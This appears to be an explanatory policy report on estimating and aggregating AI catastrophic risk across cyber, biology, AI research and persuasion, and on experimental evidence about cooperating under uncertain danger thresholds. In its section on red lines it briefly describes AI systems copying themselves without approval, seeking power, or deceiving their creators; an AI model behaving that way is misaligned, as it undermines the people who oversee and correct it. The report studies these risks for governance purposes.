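The same formula cannot produce a figure for biology because researchers cannot observe any of its three terms. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has seen a modern one succeed from beginning to end, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each term, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

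Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI tests mostly cover the early stages, where the main obstacle is information, while later stages depend more on materials and practical skill. This gap is serious because help with the hardest stages could raise attackers' overall chance of success the most. If attackers already pass a stage 90% of the time, help there can raise their overall chance by at most about a ninth, but if they pass it only 1% of the time, help could in principle raise that chance a hundredfold.

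Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also underestimate the risk when attackers have several ways to get past a stage. If there are two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Experts disagree about how many such ways exist.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a floor for biology would require but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, which they haven't done yet, and simulations would combine their estimates. The floor might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulations and the gain came from the stages that now hold attackers back.

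### Measuring AI research by its speed

Anterola and colleagues would set the minimum for automated AI research at five times the earlier rate of progress for at least three months, measured by Epoch AI's index of general capability.

This figure is meant to reconcile two company policies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which over a year gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up lasting "several months". If that means three months, it also gives one extra year of progress, because it adds four times the normal amount for a quarter of a year.

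Mythos Preview falls well short of the test's proposed floor of five times the earlier trend. Anthropic's score on its own version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4. Progress could continue at that pace for years without reaching the floor, even though it would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's policy. The test also can't show whether AI caused the faster progress or the company simply bought more computers.

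### What other methods can add up

Engineers in older industries often estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they trace the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster and estimate how likely each one is. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors search for ways an AI system could harm society, record their evidence and assumptions, and assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band.

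The bands are typically a factor of ten wide, because Wisakanto and colleagues think AI's short history can't support exact probabilities. Engineers know how often a pump or valve fails, but an AI system has no comparable parts, and it may fail in ways nobody listed. The researchers' workbook comes closest to giving a total, since it combines all the assessed risks into a report card. But if one risk is between $10 billion and $100 billion a year and another is between $1 billion and $10 billion, their total could be anywhere from $11 billion to $110 billion a year.

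*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. For example, a network might connect a model's autonomy to the number of attacks one criminal can run, and that number to the resulting losses. When a new test shows that models have become more autonomous, the network updates every probability that depends on autonomy. An example network in the paper outputs the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

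Bayesian networks could be especially useful for linked danger points, because they can represent how one event makes another more likely. Engineers have already used them to model how a small failure in a chemical plant spreads. But building one takes a lot of data, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* predicts that the first networks for AI will cover only a few important thresholds. Bayesian networks therefore won't give a total risk across all domains any time soon.

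A third approach is to ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts still gave five risks a chance above 10% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken.

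Adding these 24 probabilities doesn't give the total risk either. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. The table gives the experts' estimates for the five risks they rated most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
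| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

The chance of at least one of the catastrophes would be 21.5% if they were as closely linked as possible and about 63% if they were independent. Some of the categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that AI help with a biological weapon could count under both of the first two, so adding their probabilities would count the same disaster twice. And because "more than $100 billion" has no upper limit, the survey can't show how much harm to expect.

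The experts' numbers are also opinions, and forecasts in this field have been badly wrong before, as they were in the laboratory trial with novices. The survey is probably more useful for showing which risks worry experts most than for estimating the size of any of those risks.

### Dollars, deaths and speed

Anterola and colleagues express cybersecurity risk in dollars a year, plan to count casualties for biology, and use a rate of progress for AI research. These results are in different units, so they cannot be added as they stand, and none of them covers persuasion.

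Casualties can be converted into dollars. Government agencies already put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide, for instance, whether a safer road is worth its cost. Anterola and colleagues mention this option but prefer to avoid another disputed number. However, any threshold that can be met by either a certain number of deaths or a certain dollar loss already suggests an exchange rate between the two. The table shows three such rates, using the definition of a catastrophe in xAI's safety policy that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports.

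| Definition of catastrophe | People harmed | Financial loss | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI's safety policy | More than 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues' survey | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The largest value is 200 times the smallest. Nobody wrote these definitions to set a price on life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different harms at each level of their scale may not be equally bad. But anyone who adds up the domains has to choose a rate for converting one kind of harm into another.

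The harm from faster AI research is harder to convert into dollars. Most of it is indirect, so giving it a separate value could count the same cyberattack twice, once under AI research and once under cybersecurity. It might be better to use the rate of progress to estimate how soon the other harms will arrive, and to add a separate figure for people losing control of AI systems, though nobody has a good estimate of that figure. To put a dollar value on persuasion, someone would first have to decide how much harm a changed vote does.

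### Why the least certain domain dominates

Suppose AI adds about $10 billion a year in cyber harm, and this estimate is right to within a factor of three, so the true figure is between $3.3 billion and $30 billion. Suppose AI also creates a 0.01% to 1% chance each year of a biological catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm from biology is then $1 billion to $100 billion a year, and the total is $4.3 billion to $130 billion.

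| What researchers find out | Range for the total | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $4.3–130 billion | 30 |
| Cyber harm is exactly $10 billion | $11–110 billion | 10 |
| The chance of a biological catastrophe is exactly 0.1% | $13.3–40 billion | 3 |

Even if cyber harm were known exactly, the total risk would still be uncertain by a factor of ten. A modest improvement in the biology estimate would help more than further work on the cyber estimate, even though cybersecurity has the best data.

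Averaging over the uncertainty also gives more weight to biology. If the yearly chance is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 1%, it is as likely to be below 0.1% as above it, but its average is about 0.21%. Expected harm from biology is then about $21 billion, more than twice what the middle value of 0.1% would give. A small possibility that the risk is high can therefore account for much of the total.

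Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't help much in measuring the risk. Ten years without a biological catastrophe would be 99.9% likely if the yearly chance were 0.01%, and still 90% likely if it were 1%.

The dollar value placed on each death matters just as much. A $10 trillion catastrophe could be a million deaths valued at $10 million each. At $100,000 each, the same deaths would count as $100 billion, and expected harm from biology would fall to between $10 million and $1 billion a year. Cybersecurity would then account for most of the total, even though the actual dangers were the same.

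### Is a total worth calculating?

One objection to calculating a total is that it makes guesses look precise. A figure such as $67.9 billion is given to three digits, but its baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten. Policymakers may remember the number without the assumptions behind it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* raises a similar concern about single-number estimates and recommends ranges of probability instead.

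The usual reply is that people who choose between domains are already comparing the risks, even if they never write down a total. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would cut the $10 billion of cyber harm by a tenth, and the other would cut the chance of the $10 trillion biological catastrophe by a tenth. If the government wants to prevent the most expected harm and picks the cyber programme, it is acting as if the yearly chance of the catastrophe were below 0.1%.

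Companies make similar choices when they decide which safeguards are enough. A risk tolerance is the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies, and all of them scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. The evaluation also gave credit for tolerances described in words, so missing numbers alone can't explain the low scores. Many policies relied on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" but included no method for measuring them. The evaluation covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

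A company that states no risk tolerance still implies one through its safeguards, but outsiders have trouble working out what it is or noticing when it loosens. Even clearly stated tolerances would not automatically produce a total. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that companies could express them as economic damage for cybersecurity and deaths for biology, which can't be added together without a common unit.

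The reply is right that nobody can avoid comparing domains, but it doesn't show that anyone can calculate a precise total. The government's choice implies only that the chance of a biological catastrophe is below 0.1%. Writing the comparison down is still useful, because it lets people check whether one decision contradicts another. If the same government later treated that chance as 1% when setting its health budget, it would need to reconsider at least one of those decisions.

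The objection is strongest against a single figure presented without its parts. A more transparent estimate would include the range for each domain, the value placed on a life, and the assumptions about who can use the model. In the invented example, such an estimate would give a total of $4 billion to $130 billion a year, with a life valued at $10 million and most of the uncertainty coming from biology.

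## Is it harder to cooperate against a smooth risk than against a known threshold?

Even if researchers could draw the total risk curve, companies or states would still have to agree on where to stop. Anyone who holds back makes the whole sacrifice but shares the benefit with everyone else. Laboratory experiments suggest that people overcome this problem much more easily when they know exactly where disaster begins. The evidence is clearest for one-round games. Over several rounds, groups cope with uncertainty better than theory predicts.

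Most of the researchers had climate change in mind. In their experiments, players give up money to prevent a loss to the whole group. For AI, holding back capability would correspond to giving up money, and a danger point would correspond to the threshold at which the loss occurs.

### Why a known threshold helps

In a prisoners' dilemma, each party gains by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. In a coordination game, each party gains by contributing if it expects the others to contribute. Barrett (2013) argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a known catastrophic threshold can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, and that uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually turns it back.

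In Barrett's model, each country decides how far to cut its emissions. Every cut slows gradual warming a little, which benefits all countries, but only the country that makes the cut pays for it. If the cuts add up to less than the threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss. When each country expects the others to cut just enough for its own share to bring the total to the threshold, it does its share, because doing less would save some money but bring on the catastrophe. When each expects the others to do very little, it does very little too, because it can't prevent the catastrophe alone. Countries therefore need to settle on the better outcome together, which they can do through a treaty.

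Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players had €40 each, and unless the group paid in €120, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. They couldn't communicate, and half of the ten groups failed to reach the target. Barrett worked out what would happen if the players could sign a treaty to pay €20 each. If one player pulled out, the other five could commit to paying only €84 between them. The quitter could then do no better than pay the missing €36 and keep €4, compared with €20 under the treaty, so nobody has a reason to quit. This depends on the other five keeping their commitment, which Barrett assumes they do.

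A known threshold isn't enough to secure cooperation if the catastrophe is too mild. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must make a total of 600 units of cuts to avoid catastrophe. The cuts are worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50 units, but self-interested countries would make them only if the loss is at least 421. Uncertainty widens this gap. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 550 to 650, reducing the chance of catastrophe becomes worthwhile for the group at a loss of about 75, but self-interested countries would do so only at about 2,400.

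Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't cause the same trouble. Countries that care about expected harm can use the average loss, and expected harm still jumps at the threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) supports this with an experiment in which cooperation survived when players were unsure about the impact but collapsed when they were unsure about the threshold. This suggests that an AI agreement could survive a dispute over whether an engineered pandemic would kill one million people or ten million, but that a dispute over which AI system could help someone cause such a pandemic would be more damaging.

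### Gradual harm, an uncertain threshold and a known one

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared three versions of the problem with 300 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 10 cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group.

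A third of the groups faced only this gradual benefit. In the other groups, each player also lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. Some of these groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The rest knew only that it was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after everyone had bought their chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

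| | Gradual harm only | Uncertain threshold | Known threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total for the group (chips) | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Average target proposed | 116 | 166 | 152 |
| Average total pledged | 106 | 158 | 147 |
| Average total bought | 49 | 77 | 151 |
| Players who bought at least what they had pledged | 33% | 18% | 98% |

Eight of the 10 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of the 10 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the tenth had a 7% chance.

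Players who faced an uncertain threshold still bought more chips than those who faced only gradual harm. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that warning countries about "dangerous" climate change has probably done some good, even though nobody knows where the danger starts. But the best total was also higher with an uncertain threshold, and groups fell further short of it, buying only 39% of that total compared with 49% when the harm was gradual.

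Promises also meant less when the threshold was uncertain. In that version, 18% of players said that trust had mattered very much to their decision, compared with 58% when the threshold was known. Most also said they had used their pledge to get other people to contribute.

### The value of one more chip

The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose a group that faces the uncertain threshold has already bought more than 100 chips. One more chip makes the group one percentage point more likely to reach the threshold and avoid a loss of €15 per player. That is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also pays each player €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in total, so the group gains from chips that no individual wants to buy.

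With a known threshold of 150, and everyone buying 15 chips, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15.05.

The same calculation gives the amount of uncertainty at which the incentive disappears. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, buying an expensive chip pays only if:

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1

This requires W to be no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

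Each party's reason to hold back generally depends on how steeply expected harm rises with the next step in capability. In the earlier four-domain example, one point of capability added 40 units of harm at the steepest part of the staircase, but only about 2.8 on the smooth curve. A developer deciding whether to go one point further on the smooth curve would therefore have about a fourteenth as much reason to stop. It would also count only the harm it expected to suffer itself. A company would suffer a tiny part of the harm from a pandemic, while a large country would suffer much more, so states may have a stronger incentive to hold back than companies.

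### How precisely people need to know the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the dividing line of 15.8 chips in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They ran the same game with 500 students, using five ranges all centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Result for the 10 groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
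| 150 | 0 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match those in the three-way comparison, so the two studies appear to share those groups. The new evidence comes from the three ranges in between, which were tested on 30 groups in total.

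The figure of 15.8 chips applies only to this game, because it depends on the size of the loss and the cost of preventing it. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough. A catastrophe bad enough for every party could therefore give each of them reason to hold back despite wide uncertainty, provided they expected to suffer the loss themselves and believed that holding back a little more would make it noticeably less likely.

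### Splitting one loss between several danger points

Barrett and Dannenberg's game has a single threshold, but the same arithmetic applies to several. The calculations below are inferred from its payoffs and are not experimental results.

Suppose the €15 loss is split into four losses of €3.75. The first has a threshold somewhere between 100 and 125 chips, the second between 125 and 150, and so on up to 200. One more chip reduces the chance of one of these losses by 1 in 25, which is worth €3.75/25, or €0.15. This is the same as before, so an expensive chip still returns €0.20. But because each loss is a quarter of the size, players would need to know its threshold to within about 4 chips, instead of about 16, for cooperation to pay.

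Players might fail to cooperate even if they knew every threshold. Suppose everyone knows that the four losses occur if the group buys fewer than 120, 140, 160 and 180 chips respectively, and that the players share the purchases equally. The table shows what one player would save and lose by buying nothing while the others kept buying their shares.

| Chips bought by the group | Saved by buying nothing | Lost by buying nothing |
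|---|---|---|
| 120 | €3.00 | €4.35 |
| 140 | €5.00 | €4.45 |
| 160 | €7.00 | €4.55 |
| 180 | €9.00 | €4.65 |

Self-interest can keep the group at 120 chips, but not at any of the higher levels. Yet each player would end up with €31 if the group bought 180 chips, and only €22.75 if it bought 120. If the whole €15 loss came whenever the group bought fewer than 180 chips, a player who bought nothing would save €9 but lose €15.90, so self-interest could keep the group at 180.

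Splitting the loss weakens cooperation here because the four thresholds are far enough apart that one player's withdrawal triggers only one loss. If they were close together, a single withdrawal could trigger several losses, which would restore the incentive to contribute. Linked danger points make harm more abrupt, but they could therefore also give people a stronger reason to stop before the merged threshold, if they knew where it was.

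### When the fair share is unclear

The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could divide the target equally. AI companies differ in size and in how advanced their models are, so they would probably disagree about how much each should give up.

The first of two experiments in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts* (Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf, 2021) compared steady harm with a known threshold, using 120 people in groups of three. The players ran imaginary businesses beside a lake. In the basic version, each player had 30 units of pollution per round and could treat a unit for $1 million or dump it in the lake. When the harm was steady, every dumped unit cost the group $2 million, but the player who dumped it paid only a third of that, so dumping was always cheaper for the individual. When there was a threshold, dumping cost the group nothing unless it dumped more than 45 of its 90 units,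 in which case it cost $180 million.

Players who started with equal amounts of pollution treated about 12% of it when harm rose steadily and about 35% when harm jumped at a threshold. Many groups still failed in the threshold version, because they had to treat half of their pollution to avoid the large cost. Players were more willing to treat over half of their own pollution if the previous round had shown that the group needed them to. This fits the idea that a threshold can make cooperation serve the individual's own interest.

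In the second experiment, with 129 people, some groups had to treat 47 units, which three people can't divide equally. They cooperated about as much as groups with an easily divided target of 45. Kas and colleagues call the 47-unit threshold "ambiguous", but the players knew exactly where it was. The result therefore suggests that people can cope with some confusion about who should do what. The experiment didn't test how they would cope if they didn't know where the threshold was.

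*Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, ongoing work by Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, also found that the 624 people in its experiment contributed more when their group had to reach a threshold than when every contribution helped equally. They contributed even more when missing the threshold caused a loss.

### Repeated games

AI developers watch and respond to what their rivals do, so games with several rounds may be a better guide than single-round games.

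In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues put 180 students into groups of six to play a ten-round game. Each player started with €40 and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group missed the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Every group that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. Groups did worse when the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240, although early, credible commitments helped them.

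Some groups didn't even know the odds. Before the game, a randomly chosen participant had decided how many balls to assign to each possible threshold, without knowing what the task was for. A ball drawn at the end determined the threshold. These groups cooperated the least. This version is closest to the situation with AI, where nobody has reliable odds for where the danger points are. However, *threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* found that groups who knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups who knew its range. That study used a game about sharing a natural resource, which may explain the different result.

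*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar game with 240 people in Australia. To test early warnings, the experimenters unexpectedly told some groups halfway through that the threshold lay in a narrower range. The table compares what groups paid with two predictions, the total that would be best for the group and the total that self-interest should produce. For the groups that received a warning, both predictions use the new range.

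| What the group knew | Average total paid | Best total for the group | Self-interest prediction | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | $120 | $120 | 90% |
| Range of $0–240 | $101 | $107 | $11 | 42% |
| Range narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | $156 | $99 | 38% |
| Range narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | $132 | $125 | 61% |

The groups that faced the widest range paid about nine times what would be expected from self-interested players, and nearly the amount that would have been best for the group. They had only a 42% chance of avoiding the loss, mostly because the range was so wide. Even the best amount would have left a 56% chance of catastrophe, and guaranteed safety would have cost them every dollar they had. Uncertainty made these players less safe, but they kept cooperating, whereas players in the one-round games largely gave up.

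One likely reason is that many people will contribute as long as others do. In a single round they know only what others have pledged, but over ten rounds they can see who has contributed and respond.

### Early warnings

The narrower warning clearly increased what groups paid in the second half of the game, while the wider one had no significant effect. Even the narrower warning may not have made groups safer, because the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each condition. Only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety. That was $22 per player, just $2 more than an equal share of the expected threshold.

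A warning can also show that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 people in groups of five in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Some groups were told at the start that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They contributed more than groups that never received a warning, but not significantly more than groups that had known from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. The warnings seemed to help groups reach their original target of about 100, but might not have been enough to get them to 150.

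This larger experiment also suggests that uncertainty matters most when safety is expensive. Groups facing an uncertain threshold between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100. But uncertainty lowered contributions when the average threshold was 150, which would take three-quarters of the players' money instead of half.

For AI, a warning might come from a larger laboratory trial showing how capable a model must be to help novices make a weapon. The experiments suggest that the warning would have to locate the danger point quite precisely to change what companies do, and that it would work better if it came before companies had done most of the work on a model past that point.

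### What the games leave out

Most players were students, and none could lose more than a few tens of euros or dollars. They were anonymous, and in most games they could communicate only by proposing and pledging numbers. Governments and companies can negotiate for months, inspect each other and sign contracts. They also answer to voters or investors, and face far larger gains and losses. It is hard to know whether these differences would make them more careful or more tempted to cheat.

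The games also omit any gain from racing ahead. A player who doesn't contribute only keeps the money, but an AI company that pushes ahead may take customers from its rivals, and a state may gain military power. A large enough gain can remove the advantage of a known threshold, as a small change to Barrett and Dannenberg's game shows. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150, and each player receives a bonus of €1 for every chip they don't buy. If everyone is buying 15 chips, a player who switches to buying none saves €6, collects another €15 in bonuses and loses €15.75. That player comes out €5.25 ahead by causing the catastrophe, although everyone would be better off if all ten kept buying than if all ten stopped.

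Contributions in these games also add up, so one player can give more when another gives less. Restraint in AI doesn't always work that way, because a single developer could pass a danger point while all the others held back. Each developer would need to trust every other developer capable of passing it. But only a few companies and states can build the most advanced systems, and Barrett's model suggests that cooperation is easier in small groups.

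Agreements can also create incentives that wouldn't otherwise exist. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that don't join, which makes joining worthwhile if most other countries have joined. An AI agreement could similarly penalize companies or states that cross a trigger threshold, for example by cutting off their access to advanced chips. They would then have a clear reason to stop at the threshold, even if the danger point remained uncertain.

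## Should agreements target each danger point separately?

Even if penalties make a trigger threshold worth respecting, negotiators still have to decide what it should measure. Most existing rules set a separate threshold for each domain.

Separate thresholds for each danger work well for deciding which safeguards a model needs and when. They are less effective at limiting total risk, because they miss some harms and let others add up without crossing any threshold. Companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves.

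### Why draw a line in each domain?

An agreement can set an exact limit even when the danger point is uncertain. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to threaten a country's power grid, but an agreement can name a test, such as taking over a particular simulated network, and anyone can check which models have passed it. The players in the laboratory games cooperated best when they knew exactly how much they had to do, and a named test gives negotiators something equally definite to agree on.

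Domains also need different safeguards. In cybersecurity, defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic now sorts security professionals into three tiers. Those in the first tier can analyse malicious software and check for flaws, and those in the second can also stage attacks on systems they have permission to test. The third tier, for organisations that test systems such as power grids, has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

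Anthropic tested these settings on ten multi-stage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. For an unverified user, its filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the first tier, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. In the second, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

A blanket limit on AI models' cyber skills would greatly hinder defenders. Between April and July 2026, organisations in an Anthropic programme used the company's Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems. Security teams have a good reason to attack their own networks. Few people have as good a reason to make a dangerous virus, so a biology agreement could be much stricter.

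The usefulness of separate lines depends on what happens when a model crosses one. In the earlier four-domain example, lines set one standard deviation below the best guess for each danger point would be at 32 for cybersecurity, 35 for persuasion, 50 for biology and 58 for autonomy. If crossing any line meant stopping, development of general AI would have to stop at 32, and the other three lines would have no effect.

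If each line triggered safeguards only in its own domain, AI could advance to 50. Expected harm at that level would be about 8 units instead of 22, assuming the safeguards for cybersecurity and persuasion worked perfectly.

Finally, an agreement can start where the evidence is best. That is currently cybersecurity, where independent testers can watch a model carry out an entire attack. Governments might have to wait years for an equally good test in biology.

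### How current rules divide the risk

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could choose its own domains and thresholds, and the results vary widely. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 METR count of twelve published safety policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions under which the company would halt development.

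The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more uniform. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These closely match the four domains. However, companies still define the risk levels within each. The Code also asks them to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable.

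Crossing a trigger threshold usually brings in safeguards, but proposals for international red lines go further and would ban some AI behaviors and uses entirely. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. They covered AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their creators. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

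Some of these red lines describe an ability, which developers can test before release. Others describe behaviour, such as seeking power, which may not appear in a test. An agreement could forbid both, but inspectors would find the red lines on abilities much easier to enforce.

### One domain, three policies

The table sets out the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared, in plainer language than the companies use.

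| Policy | Level | What the model must be able to do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | No threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Single level | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | None stated |
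| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None stated |

Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. This avoids risk creep, because other companies' models can't make the added harm look smaller.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The February 2026 version dropped the category without settling either question. Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed changes to the policy since the previous report. The list included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, but no cyber threshold.

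The three tiers for security professionals show that a company can have strict safeguards in a domain where its policy sets no threshold. But Anthropic could loosen those safeguards without violating any threshold in its policy, and outsiders would have no published standard for judging the change.

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so companies could agree on a common line there. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies, which is a problem because GPT-6 Astra has already reached it. Companies would therefore find it easier to agree on a level that the leading models have already passed than on one that the next models will be at.

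### Several agreements at once

If each domain needs its own agreement, supporters must decide whether to pursue them all together. *Too many charities?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2013) studied a similar problem in an experiment with 192 people, mostly students in Bologna, who played in groups of four for 12 rounds.

Each player had 55 tokens per round to keep or give to shared projects. A project paid out only if it received at least 132 of the group's 220 tokens. Otherwise, the players lost whatever they had given to it. Some groups had one project, which paid each player a bonus of 30 points on top of a return on the tokens. Others had the same project and three more, whose bonuses were equal, smaller or larger.

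| Projects available | Average given per player (tokens) | Rounds in which the group funded a project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37.4 | About 80% |
| Four with equal bonuses | 28.3 | 48% |
| One, plus three with smaller bonuses | 36.2 | About 80% |
| One, plus three with larger bonuses | 27.2 | 38% |

Extra projects did harm when players couldn't tell which one the others would choose, partly because people split their tokens and partly because they gave less. With four equal projects, the average group gave about 113 tokens in total, too few to fund one project even if everyone had chosen the same one. Groups learned, though, and from the fifth round onwards more than half succeeded in each round.

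The last row is the most interesting for AI. In it, the original project stood out because it was the only one with a different bonus, so players could have coordinated on it. They mostly tried for the three better ones instead and ended up worse off. Cybersecurity similarly stands out because it has the best tests, but governments that think biology is more dangerous may not coordinate on it.

The parallel is limited because these groups could afford only one project, whereas governments can sign several agreements. A treaty on cyberattacks doesn't replace one on biological weapons. The experiment applies best to the early stages, when officials and diplomats have time for only one serious negotiation. At that stage, four equally prominent campaigns could well do worse than one.

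### Starting with an easy agreement

Another option is to start with a small commitment and build up. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this in Beijing with groups of four. In each round, every player had 20 points and could contribute either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stakes.

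All the groups faced a stake of 14 points from the seventh round to the twelfth, but they reached it in different ways.

| Stake in rounds 1–6 | Groups in which all four paid in round 12 |
|---|---|
| 14 points from the start | 3 of 18 |
| 2 points, then a jump to 14 | 6 of 18 |
| 2 points, rising by 2 each round | 11 of 18 |

A self-interested player who is willing to take fair gambles should pay if the chance that the other three will pay is at least 50%. That threshold is the same for stakes of 2 and 14 points, so the small stakes didn't make paying a better bet. According to Ye and colleagues, the small stakes changed what players expected of one another. People will risk 2 points on strangers, and each success makes a slightly larger risk seem reasonable. That trust doesn't reliably carry over when the stake jumps from 2 points to 14.

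When the researchers reshuffled everyone into new groups, players from the gradual version were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to pay. They became less willing to pay when their new partners let them down.

The game resembles AI in that a single party that refuses can spoil the result for everyone. But a player who refused gained nothing from the others' restraint, while an AI company that breaks an agreement might take customers from rivals that keep it. The temptation to break the agreement would probably grow as its limits became more costly.

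An earlier experiment, *One Step at a Time* (Asher, Casaburi and colleagues, 2008), did let players profit from others' efforts. Each member of a four-person group received 25 points per round. If the group gave enough to reach a threshold, every player, including those who had given nothing, received 1.6 times the average contribution. Over ten rounds, the threshold either rose from 10 to 100 points or fell from 100 to 10. At a threshold of 60 points, groups with rising thresholds succeeded nearly 60% of the time, compared with only 10% for groups with falling thresholds.

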